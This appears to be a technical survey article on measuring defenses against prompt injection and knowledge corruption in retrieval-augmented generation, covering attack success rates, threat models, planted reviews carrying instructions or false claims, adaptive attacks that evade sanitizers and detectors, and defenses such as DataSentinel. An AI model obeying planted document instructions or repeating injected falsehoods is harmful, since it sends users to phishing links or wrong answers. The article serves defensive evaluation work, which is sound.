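# Evaluating Defenses Against Prompt Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation: Static and Adaptive Attacks

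## Prompt injection in retrieval systems and how it is measured

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker gets text into the model's input that leads the model to carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Systems that fetch documents before they answer are especially exposed because outsiders write many of those documents. Researchers test a defense by attacking it and counting how often the attack works. How informative that count is depends on the attacks they use.

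In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents relevant to a query and an LLM uses them to answer it.

### One question, from index to answer

A shop's website might have an assistant that answers questions about its products using manuals, help pages and customer reviews. Before any customer asks a question, the shop's software splits these documents into passages and runs each one through an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers (a vector). Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The stored vectors form the index.

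A customer now asks whether a certain kettle switches itself off. The retriever encodes the question in the same way, scores every passage for similarity to it and keeps the k best, say five. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, write this step as

Top_k { σ(E(q), E(D_i)) },  i = 1, …, N

where q is the question, D_1 to D_N are the stored documents, E is the encoder and σ is a similarity function, for instance the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The software then assembles a prompt out of the developer's instruction, the question and the five passages. The LLM generates an answer from that prompt, and the customer reads it.

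The outsider's text enters the system at the very start, because anyone with an account can post a review and every review is indexed with everything else. Suppose a reviewer writes two sentences about how the kettle switches off, then a third instructing any AI assistant to send the reader to a certain website for a warranty check. The first two sentences make the passage similar to the customer's question, so the retriever selects the whole passage, including the instruction.

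The attacker in this story changed neither the model nor the customer's prompt. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of attack as the central problem of RAG security. Of the 64 attack papers it reviews, 42 describe attacks that begin by planting content before retrieval, though some of these plant only false facts, without instructions. Besides reviews, attackers can plant text in public websites, social media posts, code repositories and emails, according to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). That paper also reports that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when a person reading the page could not see the text.

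### The notation

By the time the LLM starts work, all of this machinery has reduced to one string of text. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, a platform for running attacks against defenses, write

R = g(I_t ⊕ C)

Here g is the LLM, I_t is the target instruction (what the user wants done), C is the context (the retrieved passages), ⊕ joins two strings end to end, and R is the response. The attacker inserts an injected prompt, which contains an injected instruction I_s, into C. This produces a contaminated context C′, and the system returns g(I_t ⊕ C′). The target task is what the user asked for, and the injected task is what the attacker wants done. The attacker cannot control I_t or g. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes this setting as a trusted prompt combined with untrusted data.

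The formula covers only what happens after retrieval. A tester who writes the injected prompt directly into C, as Geng and colleagues do, assumes that the retriever has already fetched the malicious passage. A real attacker would first have to get that passage into the top k, so the success rate per question asked may well be lower than the rate on contexts the tester has contaminated by hand.

### Why the model has no built-in boundary

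Prompt injection is possible because ⊕ only joins strings. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. Programs query databases in SQL, and attackers learned to type SQL commands into web forms and have the database run them. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the user's value separately, so the database engine can never run the value as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, including those of both the instruction and the document. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

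Developers use role tags to label one stretch of a chat model's input as the user's message and another as the output of a tool such as a search engine. They train the model to give tool output less authority, but the tags sit in the same stream of tokens as everything else. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the tags matter inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then ran it on a conversation in which they had put everything, including the model's own earlier reasoning, inside user tags. The classifier gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and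 a 2% probability of being user text, which showed that their style had outweighed the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

The 85% comes from one short conversation about gardening on one open model, although Ye and colleagues report similar results on others. The link with attack success is a correlation. Models can also resist attacks without having a boundary. In another of their experiments, a plain fake command hidden in a web page worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Training makes models more resistant to attacks like that, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep treating a document as a document however someone words it.

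### Direct, indirect, and the "Direct attack"

The vocabulary is confusing, and the word "direct" causes most of the trouble.

In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker writes something that the system later reads, like the kettle review, and the victim is the user or whoever else relies on the answer. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, when most work on prompt injection still assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. That older case is called *direct prompt injection*. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, applies the term to user input that changes the model's behavior in unintended ways. The victim of a direct injection is often the company that runs the application, for instance when a user gets the application to reveal its private instructions.

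The two cases also differ in what the attacker can observe. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé, perhaps in white letters on a white page. The applicant may never be able to query the screening system or see its response, whereas someone who types attacks into a chat window sees every reply.

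In benchmarks, the *Direct attack* is an injected prompt that contains only the injected task, with no added tricks. Geng and colleagues use this name; Liu and colleagues had called much the same thing the naive attack. "Direct" describes the wording, but the attack is still a case of indirect prompt injection because the text arrives inside a document. From here on, "Direct" with a capital letter always means the benchmark attack.

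Jailbreaking is also confused with prompt injection. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two by whose task the model ends up doing. A jailbreaker has a request that the model would refuse as unsafe, and rewords it until the model complies. An injector gets the model to drop someone else's request and do a different task. That task may be harmless in itself, such as recommending a brand of kettle, which safety training would not make a model refuse. Others use the terms differently. An earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01* entry gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, and the 2025 version makes jailbreaking one form of prompt injection. In "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking.

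The distinction drawn by Liu and colleagues is the useful one for testing a RAG defense. Under it, the tester has to check whether the model did the attacker's task, regardless of whether the output was harmful.

A planted document can also mislead the model with a false statement and no instruction, an attack known as knowledge corruption. Liu and colleagues use "prompt injection" only for planted text that includes an instruction, but the two attacks are hard to tell apart when the user's task is to answer a question from documents and the attacker's task is to have it answered wrongly.

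### Attack success rate and utility

Suppose the shop puts a defense in front of its assistant and tests it on 100 questions. For each question, the tester inserts one injected prompt into the context, and a judge (a fixed rule or another LLM) determines whether the model carried out the injected task. If the model did so in 12 cases, the attack success rate (ASR) is 12/100, or 0.12.

The tester then runs the same 100 questions with the defense still on but no injected prompts. The assistant answers 91 correctly, so its *clean utility* is 0.91. *Utility under attack* is the same measure with the injected prompts in place. If the assistant answers 84 correctly in that run, its utility under attack is 0.84.

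Utility under attack and ASR need not add up to 1, so an ASR of 0.12 does not imply a utility of 0.88. The model can resist the injection and still get the answer wrong, or it can answer correctly and then add the attacker's link. The second case must be common. When Geng and colleagues ran the Direct attack on an undefended model with questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, they measured a utility of 0.56 and an ASR of 0.86. If both figures are shares of the same set of answers, at least 42% of the answers counted as both correct and hijacked. Liu and colleagues formally define the attack as making the model do the injected task "instead of" the target task, which, read strictly, excludes these cases. Excluding them seems wrong for an evaluator, because a customer who gets the right answer about the kettle together with a phishing link is still a victim.

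These numbers mean little without the same measurements for the undefended system. If the assistant without its defense answers 93 clean questions correctly and follows 70 of the injected prompts, the defense has prevented 58 hijackings but lost two correct answers. If the undefended assistant follows only 13, the defense has prevented only one hijacking, although the ASR with the defense is 0.12 in both cases.

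An undefended model can have a low attack success rate simply because it cannot do the injected task, even when asked openly. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how well each model did the injected task on its own and treated that as a ceiling on attack success. Averaged over their tasks, a template attack succeeded more often on larger models (a correlation of 0.63 across ten LLMs), which they suspected was because larger models follow instructions better. This pattern may not hold today, since the models date from 2023 and developers have since trained many models specifically to resist injection, but evaluations still need a baseline.

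Clean utility needs to be reported alongside ASR because an assistant that refuses every question has an ASR of zero. Attention Tracker, one of the defenses tested by Geng and colleagues, comes close to this. Its average ASR never rose above 0.01, but its average clean utility was 0.15, against 0.74 with no defense. Attention Tracker is a detection-based defense, meaning that it flags suspicious contexts and blocks the answer. Geng and colleagues report no utility under attack for such defenses, since a flagged context produces no answer to score. Two error rates describe a detector in more detail. The false positive rate is the share of clean contexts that it flags, each of which leaves the user without an answer. The false negative rate is the share of contaminated contexts that it lets through. The false negative rate can exceed the ASR, because an injected prompt that gets past the detector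 may still fail to influence the model.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A *static attack* is one whose wording the tester fixes before seeing the defense. The tester fills in the injected task and runs the same text against every defense in the comparison.

An *adaptive attack* is tailored to the defense under test. The attacker either knows how the defense works and writes an injection to evade it, or tries an injection and revises it based on the result.

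The difference matters because an ASR depends on both the defense and the attack. Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer, a defense that tries to remove injected text from the context before the LLM answers. Its ASR, averaged over 13 datasets, was 0.04 against a static template that combines several known tricks, 0.11 against the Direct attack, and 0.86 against an adaptive attack in which a second LLM kept rewriting the injected prompt. The first figure alone would give a badly misleading picture of the defense. Ye and colleagues offer one possible reason for such gaps. A model may resist an injection because it recognizes that the text came from a document, which should carry over to new wordings, or because the text resembles attacks from its training, which may not. A static test made of familiar attacks cannot distinguish between these two causes. A low ASR is also weaker evidence than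 a high one. A high ASR shows that the defense fails, since the tester has the successful attacks in hand, but a low ASR shows only that the tested attacks, as worded, mostly did not work, and it is little evidence about attacks that nobody tried.

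## Choosing the threat and building the test cases

Before writing any injected prompts, a tester has to decide what the attacker can do. Each decision changes the ASR even when the defense stays the same, so two ASRs are comparable only if the testers made the same decisions. Xu and colleagues compared four well-known RAG security results and concluded that nobody could rank them, because the attackers had different targets, access and budgets. They ask researchers to state all three with every result, along with whether the attacker knew about the defense.

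### What the attacker can write and know

The weakest realistic attacker adds one new document to a collection, as the kettle reviewer does. A stronger one can edit documents that readers already trust, such as the kettle's manual. Geng and colleagues insert the injected prompt at the beginning, middle or end of the context and leave the rest unchanged. When the context consists of several retrieved passages, an insertion in the middle can land inside a genuine one, which the reviewer could not do. A defense that discards whole passages would then lose genuine text along with the injection, so its utility under attack would look worse than against a reviewer.

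The format of the test documents also matters. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a web survey that confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, roughly 70% of them in HTML that browsers do not display, such as comments and metadata. If the shop's software keeps that HTML when it indexes a page, the injections reach the model without any human having seen them, whereas stripping it out keeps them from the model. Pasting plain text into the prompt skips this step, so it is better to run the test documents through the real loading software.

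The threat also depends on whether the attacker knows what the user will ask. Writing a passage for one known question is much easier than writing one for whatever customers may ask about kettles next month. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 target questions the attacker has not seen or try to extract documents whose content the attacker does not yet know. Only 2 of 56 defense papers and 1 of 15 evaluation papers focus on such attackers, so most published evidence about defenses concerns attackers who chose their questions in advance.

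The number of planted passages matters most for defenses that compare passages with one another, because a single false review stands out among five passages, but four false ones look like a consensus.

The position of the injected text and the length of the context around it also affect the result, though not in a simple way. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant by sending it emails. On level 1, the assistant summarized two emails, and the attacker's came last. On level 2, it summarized ten, with the attacker's in the middle. Level 1 had the lowest success rate of the four levels when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. Teams that beat the contest's text classifier needed an average of 157 submissions on level 1 and 49 on level 2, although some had probably learned on level 1 what worked on level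 2. The position of the attacker's email and the number of emails changed together, so the contest cannot separate their effects.

Geng and colleagues report the opposite for some tasks. They use two versions of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The Direct attack's ASR on an undefended model is 0.50 on the short version and 0.14 on the long one, whose contexts are about five times as long. But the ASR is 0.85 on GovReport, where the model summarizes government reports of about the same length as the long HotpotQA contexts. This may be because a summary has to cover the whole context, while a model answering a question can skip most of it. A tester cannot predict from an ASR on short contexts whether it will rise or fall on longer ones. The test should use the same task as the real system and contexts of the same length.

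Finally, the tester chooses the attacker's goal. In the contest, the attacker had to make the assistant send an email to a given address with given content. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who wants the system to give fluent answers that tell the user nothing. In PoisonedRAG, an attack that many later papers build on, the attacker wants the system to give a particular false answer. The table shows how much the four setups differ.

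| Test | Planted text | Knowledge of the question | Retrieval | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, main test | One injected prompt inside the context | Writer sees question and context | Assumed | Link, promotion, false denial of access or fake system failure |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | One whole email | Topic of the request known | Tested on two of four levels | An unauthorized email with the right address and content |
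| Zhang and colleagues | One document per question | Exact question known | Tested | A fluent but useless answer |
| PoisonedRAG | Five passages per question | Exact question known | Tested | A chosen false answer |

### From retrieval to a completed attack

Because Geng and colleagues put the injected prompt straight into the context, their ASR is conditional on retrieval. The rate that matters to the shop is the end-to-end ASR:

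end-to-end ASR = P(retrieved) × P(followed | retrieved)

The second factor is the probability that the model carries out the injected task given that the injected text is in its context. The product has no other terms because a model cannot follow text it never receives.

Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions about kettles and the malicious review makes the top five for 120 of them, so P(retrieved) is 0.12. For the second factor, we can use the ASR of 0.49 that Geng and colleagues measured for the Direct attack without a defense on Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset of real search queries. The end-to-end ASR is then 0.12 × 0.49, or about 0.059, which is 59 hijacked answers. With PISanitizer, the conditional ASR on NQ was 0.10, which would reduce the hijacked answers to 12.

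The defense removes about four fifths of the hijackings by either the conditional or the end-to-end rate, because P(retrieved) is the same with and without the defense. A conditional test therefore works well for comparing defenses that act after retrieval on the same injected text. It cannot be used to estimate how many customers will be harmed, or to show the benefit of a defense that keeps bad passages out of the top five.

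The conditional test can also overstate the success of an attacker who keeps rewriting the text. Each rewrite changes the passage's vector and may push the passage out of the top five, but the conditional test ignores this effect. To account for it, the tester has to run every rewritten version through the retriever again.

P(retrieved) depends on which questions the evaluator counts. Zhang and colleagues tested a full pipeline with one malicious document per question and a retriever that returned five documents. Each malicious document opened with the target question, continued with text meant to keep it relevant, and ended with material that made the evidence seem uncertain or contradictory. With GTR-base as the retriever, the malicious document reached the top five for 94.2% of the NQ questions and 98.7% of the HotpotQA questions. The same retriever could produce both these figures and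 the shop's 12%, because a document that contains the exact text of a question will nearly always be retrieved for that question but hardly ever for most others.

The same experiment shows why evaluations should report both factors. With Llama-2-7B as the generator, the attack produced useless answers to 92.3% of the NQ questions and 79.9% of the HotpotQA questions. If these are shares of the same questions as the retrieval rates, the attack succeeded on about 98% of the retrieved documents for NQ and 81% for HotpotQA. The retriever fetched the document slightly more often on HotpotQA, so the weaker result there came from the generator, which would have been unclear from the end-to-end figure alone.

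The attack also could not be split neatly into a part for the retriever and a part for the model. When Zhang and colleagues removed the middle portion, which they had written partly to help retrieval, the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 81% to 71% and outright refusals rose from 13% to 24%. They think the model refused because the text jumped abruptly from the question to the doubtful evidence. Removing the copied question instead left a success rate of 74%, so the attack did not depend on an exact match. Fetching more documents did not weaken the attack. On NQ with Mistral-7B, the success rate rose from 86% with four documents to 92% with ten. The main experiments used Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, both from 2023, and current models may well behave differently, but the method of measuring both stages still applies.

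Real systems often have more than two stages. The email contest is a good example because Abdelnabi and colleagues recorded how far each submission got. In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, contestants made about 371,000 submissions. A submission succeeded only if the assistant received the email, the defense failed to flag it, the model called the email-sending tool, and the call contained the right address and content. On two of the four levels, a retriever had to pick the email out of a database. On the other two, the email was always in the context, which helps explain why 362,000 submissions passed the first stage. Roughly half of those escaped detection.

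| Stage reached | Not detected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| All emails in the group | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was also correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 emails in the left column count as successes, and they make up less than 1% of all submissions. The right column holds seven times as many emails that would have worked if the detectors had not caught them. Most of the emails that the detectors missed had no effect on the model.

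This has a practical consequence for anyone tempted to test the stages separately and multiply. About 50% of the emails escaped detection, and about 6.7% of all emails, detected or not, produced a fully correct tool call. Multiplying these gives 3.3%. The true rate among the same emails was 0.8%. The product in the formula above is valid only if each factor is measured on the attacks that survived the previous stage. (The contest pooled two models and several defenses, so some of the gap between the columns may reflect where teams chose to submit.)

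The figure of less than 1% shouldn't reassure a defender much, either, because it counts every failed draft and contestants could submit as many as they liked. On level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, where the attack also had to extract a confidential budget figure, 60% of the teams that tried eventually got past the text classifier, and 17% got past all the defenses used together.

Tests that follow an attack through the whole pipeline are still uncommon. Xu and colleagues name a few benchmarks that cover several stages, including SafeRAG, OpenRAG-Soc and Rag 'n Roll, but found no shared software that lets a tester plug any attack and any defense into every stage. Until such software exists, a reasonable compromise is to run the large comparison with the attack text placed directly in the context, then repeat part of it with the real retriever and report P(retrieved) next to the ASR.

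### Writing the injected tasks

PIArena's main test has 1,700 cases from 13 datasets. SQuAD v2 and three sets drawn from Dolly, a collection of instructions with reference answers, supply 200 cases each. The other nine datasets supply 100 each. Three of those nine represent RAG: NQ, MS-MARCO (another set of search queries) and HotpotQA. Each case contains the user's instruction, the context, an injected task and reference answers for both tasks.

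The attacker wants the model to do one of four things: pass on a phishing link, promote a product or company, tell the user that a quota or subscription has run out, or pretend that the system has crashed. Each goal accounts for a quarter of the cases in each dataset. Geng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the user's instruction and the context before writing each injected task, so that the task would match the topic of the text it was planted in.

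Some of the rules Geng and colleagues gave GPT-5 for writing injected tasks are worth copying. Each task must be a command that a model could carry out, not a description of an attack. Someone who has not read the context must be able to tell from the answer whether the model carried it out. The task must also be harmless enough that safety training would not make the model refuse, because that refusal would count as a success for the defense. Geng and colleagues also showed GPT-5 its earlier tasks and told it to vary the opening and sentence structure. Without this, a language model tends to write the same injection hundreds of times with different nouns, and a detector that recognizes the pattern will catch all of them.

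A case is useless if an ordinary answer already counts as doing the injected task. The tester can check for this by running the success judge on clean contexts. On NQ, the ASR was 0.03 with no attack present, which Geng and colleagues attributed to overlap between some target and injected tasks. That is small, but it would matter when judging a claim that a defense lowered the ASR from 0.05 to 0.03.

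The four goals suit a system that only answers questions, because they all show up in the text of the answer. None involves stealing private data or misusing a tool, so a company whose assistant can issue refunds or read customer records needs to add its own cases, and should probably report them separately. GPT-5 saw the user's question and all the text around the injection when it wrote the tasks, which is a generous assumption about what an attacker knows. Someone who posts a review on the shop's website can guess at the question but doesn't know which other passages will appear.

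The choice of datasets can reverse a comparison between defenses. Consider two detectors, PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, and DataSentinel, a fine-tuned language model. PromptGuard has higher clean utility averaged over all 13 datasets (0.66 against 0.55), but DataSentinel has higher clean utility averaged over the three RAG datasets (0.81 against 0.71). DataSentinel loses most of its utility on very long documents, which lowers its overall average, while PromptGuard does badly on MS-MARCO. Someone who used the overall average to choose a detector for a search assistant would pick the wrong one, at least on clean utility. The three RAG datasets contain only 300 of the 1,700 cases, so their results are worth checking separately.

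#### Easier tests and what makes them easier

Many older benchmarks use injected tasks that have nothing to do with the context. In Open-Prompt-Injection, by Liu and colleagues, the attacker replaces one standard language task, such as sentiment classification or spam detection, with another. SEP, by Zverev and colleagues, includes requests such as naming the world's longest river. Geng and colleagues ran their eight defenses on both. Attacks had an ASR of 0.0 on each benchmark against PromptGuard, Attention Tracker and PIGuard (another trained classifier), compared with 0.44 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.72 on SEP against the undefended model. On PIArena's own cases, the Direct attack had an average ASR of 0.30 against PromptGuard and 0.27 against PIGuard.

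Geng and colleagues take the low scores on the older benchmarks as a sign that evaluation has to go further. The scores may be low partly because the injected tasks are unrelated to the context, and a question about rivers in the middle of a product review is easy to spot. But the tests also differ in their user tasks and context lengths, and Open-Prompt-Injection uses its own scoring rules rather than an LLM judge like PIArena's. Geng and colleagues also do not say which attack template they ran on the two older benchmarks, which could matter a great deal. On SQuAD v2, where the injected tasks do fit the context, PromptGuard and PIGuard both score 0.0 against the Combined attack, a template that joins several known tricks. Against the Direct attack on the same dataset, they score 0.24 and 0.15. So realistic tasks can also produce scores of zero when the attack wraps them in familiar phrases.

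A tester could settle this by changing only the injected task. Using PIArena's NQ contexts, they could insert a context-free task in half the runs and one that fits the context in the other half, keep the wrapping and position identical, and compare the results. The experiment would be easy to run and would show how much testers gain by writing fitting tasks.

The results on Open-Prompt-Injection and SEP also omit the detectors' clean utility, so readers cannot tell whether a detector got its zeros by flagging nearly everything. Attention Tracker flags nearly everything on PIArena's RAG datasets, where its clean utility is 0.00, 0.00 and 0.02.

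Separate evidence suggests that older benchmarks have become too easy. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest on models that had not taken part. Of these attacks, 32% succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in documents, although its ASR had been below 5% on SEP and on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. The comparison somewhat favors the contest attacks, because contestants had refined their emails over many attempts and benchmark templates are not refined this way. But many of the successful emails read like ordinary office requests, with no suspicious phrases, so a test built from templates would probably have missed the weakness.

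#### Clean cases that look like attacks

The clean test cases need as much care as the attacks. A product manual is full of commands, such as "hold the button for five seconds", and a detector that reacts to commands will block it. Clean contexts taken from encyclopedia articles, which contain few commands, would not reveal these false positives.

Rai tested for this problem by placing the same imperative sentence in two contexts, one where it belonged and one where it was an attempt to redirect the assistant. A command to delete earlier output, for example, is normal in the manual for a disk utility but suspicious in a news article. A detector got a pair right only if it labeled both contexts correctly. The 86-million-parameter version of PromptGuard got 9% of the 120 pairs right. Across Rai's wider test set, it caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged 69% of the harmless contexts. A classifier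 from the company ProtectAI got 54% of the pairs right, and Rai's own small model, which reads the user's question together with the context, got 75%.

Rai's model had an advantage because its training data came from the same generator as the test. All the cases are also synthetic. Still, the false positive rate of 69% contrasts sharply with PromptGuard's clean utility of 0.96 on SQuAD v2 in PIArena, probably because Rai's harmless contexts include a lot of documentation and how-to text. Anyone testing a defense for a help desk should include pairs of this sort, using sentences from the real manuals.

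### Planted falsehoods

All the attacks so far, except the one by Zhang and colleagues, contain an instruction to the model. In knowledge corruption, the planted passage only contains a false statement, for instance that the kettle has no automatic switch-off and the customer must unplug it.

PoisonedRAG is the standard method. Tran and colleagues describe each planted passage as having two parts. One part makes the passage similar to the target question so that the retriever will fetch it. The other states the false claim in a way that leads the model to the attacker's answer. The attacker picks both the question and the answer beforehand. Xu and colleagues report that five passages per question gave a 97% success rate on NQ.

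Geng and colleagues tested this kind of attack on NQ against the same eight defenses. The table compares the results with those for the Direct attack on the same dataset. SecAlign++ is a version of the SecAlign model mentioned above. PromptArmor and DataFilter, like PISanitizer, are designed to remove injected text before the model answers.

| Defense | Clean utility | ASR, Direct attack | ASR, knowledge corruption |
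|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| PISanitizer | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| SecAlign++ | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DataFilter | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| PromptArmor | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| DataSentinel | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| PromptGuard | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| PIGuard | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

PIGuard has no effect on knowledge corruption, and PISanitizer stops most Direct attacks but few knowledge corruption attacks. DataSentinel does best among the defenses that leave the system usable, but knowledge corruption still succeeds against it 44% of the time.

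The defenses fail because they either check the context for instructions or train the model to ignore them, and these passages contain no instructions. The passage about the kettle gives the model information relevant to the question, as a retrieved document should, and the model uses it. A false statement about a kettle can be worded just like a true one. Detecting the false one would require some knowledge of kettles or a reason to distrust the reviewer.

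Rai's results show the same problem more clearly. His detector caught 99.4% of the attacks in its own test set but only 2 of 300 passages (0.7%) from PoisonedRAG. The same model caught 14.3% of those passages before fine-tuning, so training on instruction attacks had apparently made it less likely to flag anything else. Rai reports this and says he did not design the detector for such passages. The data he generated for training and testing did include 500 records labeled as knowledge-base poisoning, but the attacks in them were written as instructions. A reader who sees "poisoning" in a list of attacks a defense was trained on could therefore wrongly assume that the training covered false statements.

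#### Comparing and isolating passages

Some defenses use the other retrieved passages as a check. RobustRAG gives each passage to the model separately, then combines the answers by a rule that limits how much any small group can affect the result. Suppose five passages concern the kettle and one is false. The model answers four times that the kettle switches off and once that it doesn't, so the combined answer is that it does. An instruction hidden in one passage would have a similarly limited effect, since it can hijack only one of the five answers.

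For some questions, RobustRAG provably keeps the final answer correct whatever the attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls no more than a set number of passages. Xu and colleagues report that this guarantee held for 69–71% of questions on a multiple-choice dataset and 31–38% on a version with open answers. These figures are much more informative than an ordinary low ASR because they cover attacks nobody has tried, but they depend entirely on the limit on the number of malicious passages. PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question, so if the system retrieves five passages and all of them are planted, there are no answers from clean passages left to combine.

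Before the model answers, TrustRAG groups passages by vector similarity and filters out those that fit poorly with the rest. ReliabilityRAG searches for the largest set of passages that agree with each other and takes into account how reliable each source is. Both assume that poisoned passages are in the minority or stand out in some way. Xu and colleagues point out that newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the surrounding collection, which weakens that assumption.

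Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this for one simple filter, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. An AUC of 1 means that the filter separates malicious from genuine text perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. The filter's AUC was 0.76 on HotpotQA and 0.55 on NQ. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, it was 0.20, because the malicious documents read more smoothly than the genuine ones. The result shows that an attacker with a language model can easily write text that looks more normal than what real people write, but it doesn't show that TrustRAG would fail, since this filter is cruder.

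A further assumption, which gets less attention, is that the truth appears in several places. In a large collection of encyclopedia articles it usually does. In the shop, the only reliable statement about the switch-off may be one line of the manual, and three false reviews would outvote it. Weighting sources by reliability would help, provided the shop gives its manual more weight than customer reviews. Isolation also makes questions like those in HotpotQA harder to answer, because no single passage contains everything needed.

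Any test of these defenses should therefore vary the number of planted passages. The defenses were built for the case where one passage out of five is planted, so it makes sense to plant one, then two, then three, and report the ASR for each to show where they fail. The tester should also include questions where only one genuine passage has the answer. A few defenses check where a document came from before it enters the index, which would avoid the voting problem, but Xu and colleagues found only four papers out of 56 whose main defense works at that stage.

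#### One score or two

There is a good case for counting knowledge corruption toward the same ASR as prompt injection. The attacker has the same access in both attacks, both mislead the customer, and the shop won't care whether the review that corrupted its assistant's answer contained a command. Scoring the attacks separately also lets a vendor advertise the better score and leave out the other.

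Even so, it is better to report the two ASRs side by side. A combined ASR depends on how many cases of each type the tester included. On NQ, PIGuard's ASR is 0.21 for the Direct attack and 0.81 for knowledge corruption. Its combined ASR would be 0.51 with equal numbers of each, and 0.27 with nine Direct cases for every false passage. Neither combined figure describes what the shop will experience. Averaging can also hide a trade-off between defenses. PISanitizer scores 0.10 and 0.67 on the same two attacks, and DataSentinel scores 0.29 and 0.44. Their averages are almost the same, 0.39 and 0.37, but PISanitizer is clearly better against commands and DataSentinel against falsehoods.

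The two attacks also need different checks. For an injected command, the judge checks whether the model did the injected task. For a false passage, an evaluator has to compare the model's answer with both the true answer and the one the attacker wanted. In their general judging prompt, Geng and colleagues told the judge to ignore whether a response is correct. That is sensible for checking whether the model recommended a certain brand, but unsuitable for measuring utility when the attack aims to make the answer wrong. On NQ under knowledge corruption, the undefended model had a utility of 0.43 and an ASR of 0.81. If both are shares of the same answers, at least 24% of those answers counted as doing the user's task while giving the attacker's false answer.

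Any defense presented as protection for a question-answering RAG system needs both scores, reported separately. If a defense is designed only to stop instructions, its developers should say so and give the knowledge corruption score alongside that statement.

Some cases will be hard to sort. The tester should assign them by how the planted text works, since the attacker's goal alone will not settle it. The documents written by Zhang and colleagues invent enough disagreement between sources that the model won't commit to an answer, but they mostly give no orders and make no single false claim. A review might falsely state that the manual is out of date and that the current version is at a certain address, which also gets a link into the answer. A workable rule is to imagine a careful human assistant who believes everything in the passage but takes orders only from the customer. If that person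 would also give the bad answer, the case is knowledge corruption. If the attack works only because the model obeys the passage, it is prompt injection. By this rule the review is knowledge corruption, even though the goal is a phishing link.

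## What the defenses do and what each leaves open

A tester has to know how a defense works to choose attacks for it. A classifier that recognizes familiar attack phrases should be tested with attacks that don't use those phrases, and a model trained to ignore commands in documents should be tested with text that changes the answer without sounding like a command.

All eight defenses that Geng and colleagues tested in PIArena act after retrieval. Four are detectors, which determine whether the system answers. PISanitizer, DataFilter and PromptArmor are meant to delete the injected prompt so that the system can answer safely. SecAlign++ changes the model and leaves the context unchanged.

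### Detectors

When a detector flags a context, PIArena returns a fixed refusal message. Otherwise the backend LLM (the model that writes the answer) responds as usual. An attacker who can question the assistant, as the kettle reviewer can by posing as a customer, can learn from these responses. A refusal means that the detector caught the passage. A normal answer without the attacker's link means either that the passage got past the detector and the model didn't follow it, or that the retriever never fetched it.

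#### DataSentinel

DataSentinel builds on an older method, known-answer detection, which uses an LLM's weakness as an alarm. The software picks a random string, the secret key, and tells a separate LLM to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. It then appends the retrieved context. If the context contains only facts about kettles, the model should repeat the key. If it contains a command, the model may follow that instead, and the key will be missing from the output. With h for the detecting model, I_d for the instruction to repeat the key and k for the key, the rule is

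flag C if k ∉ h(I_d ⊕ C)

The detecting model never sees the user's question.

The method works only if injections can hijack the detecting model, and a model that resists them will repeat the key and miss the attack. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore fine-tuned the detecting model to be easier to hijack. They set up the training as a game between the detector and a simulated attacker:

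min_h { mean [ max_C′ ( −ℓ(k, h(I_d ⊕ C′)) − α·ℓ(y_s, g(I_t ⊕ C′)) ) ] + β · mean [ ℓ(k, h(I_d ⊕ C)) ] }

Here ℓ is a loss that decreases as a model's output approaches a given text, and y_s is the answer the attacker wants from the backend g. In the inner part, the attacker looks for a contaminated context C′ that makes the detector repeat the key and the backend do the injected task. In the outer part, training adjusts h so that its output omits the key for C′ but still includes it for the clean context C. The weights α and β were both 1.

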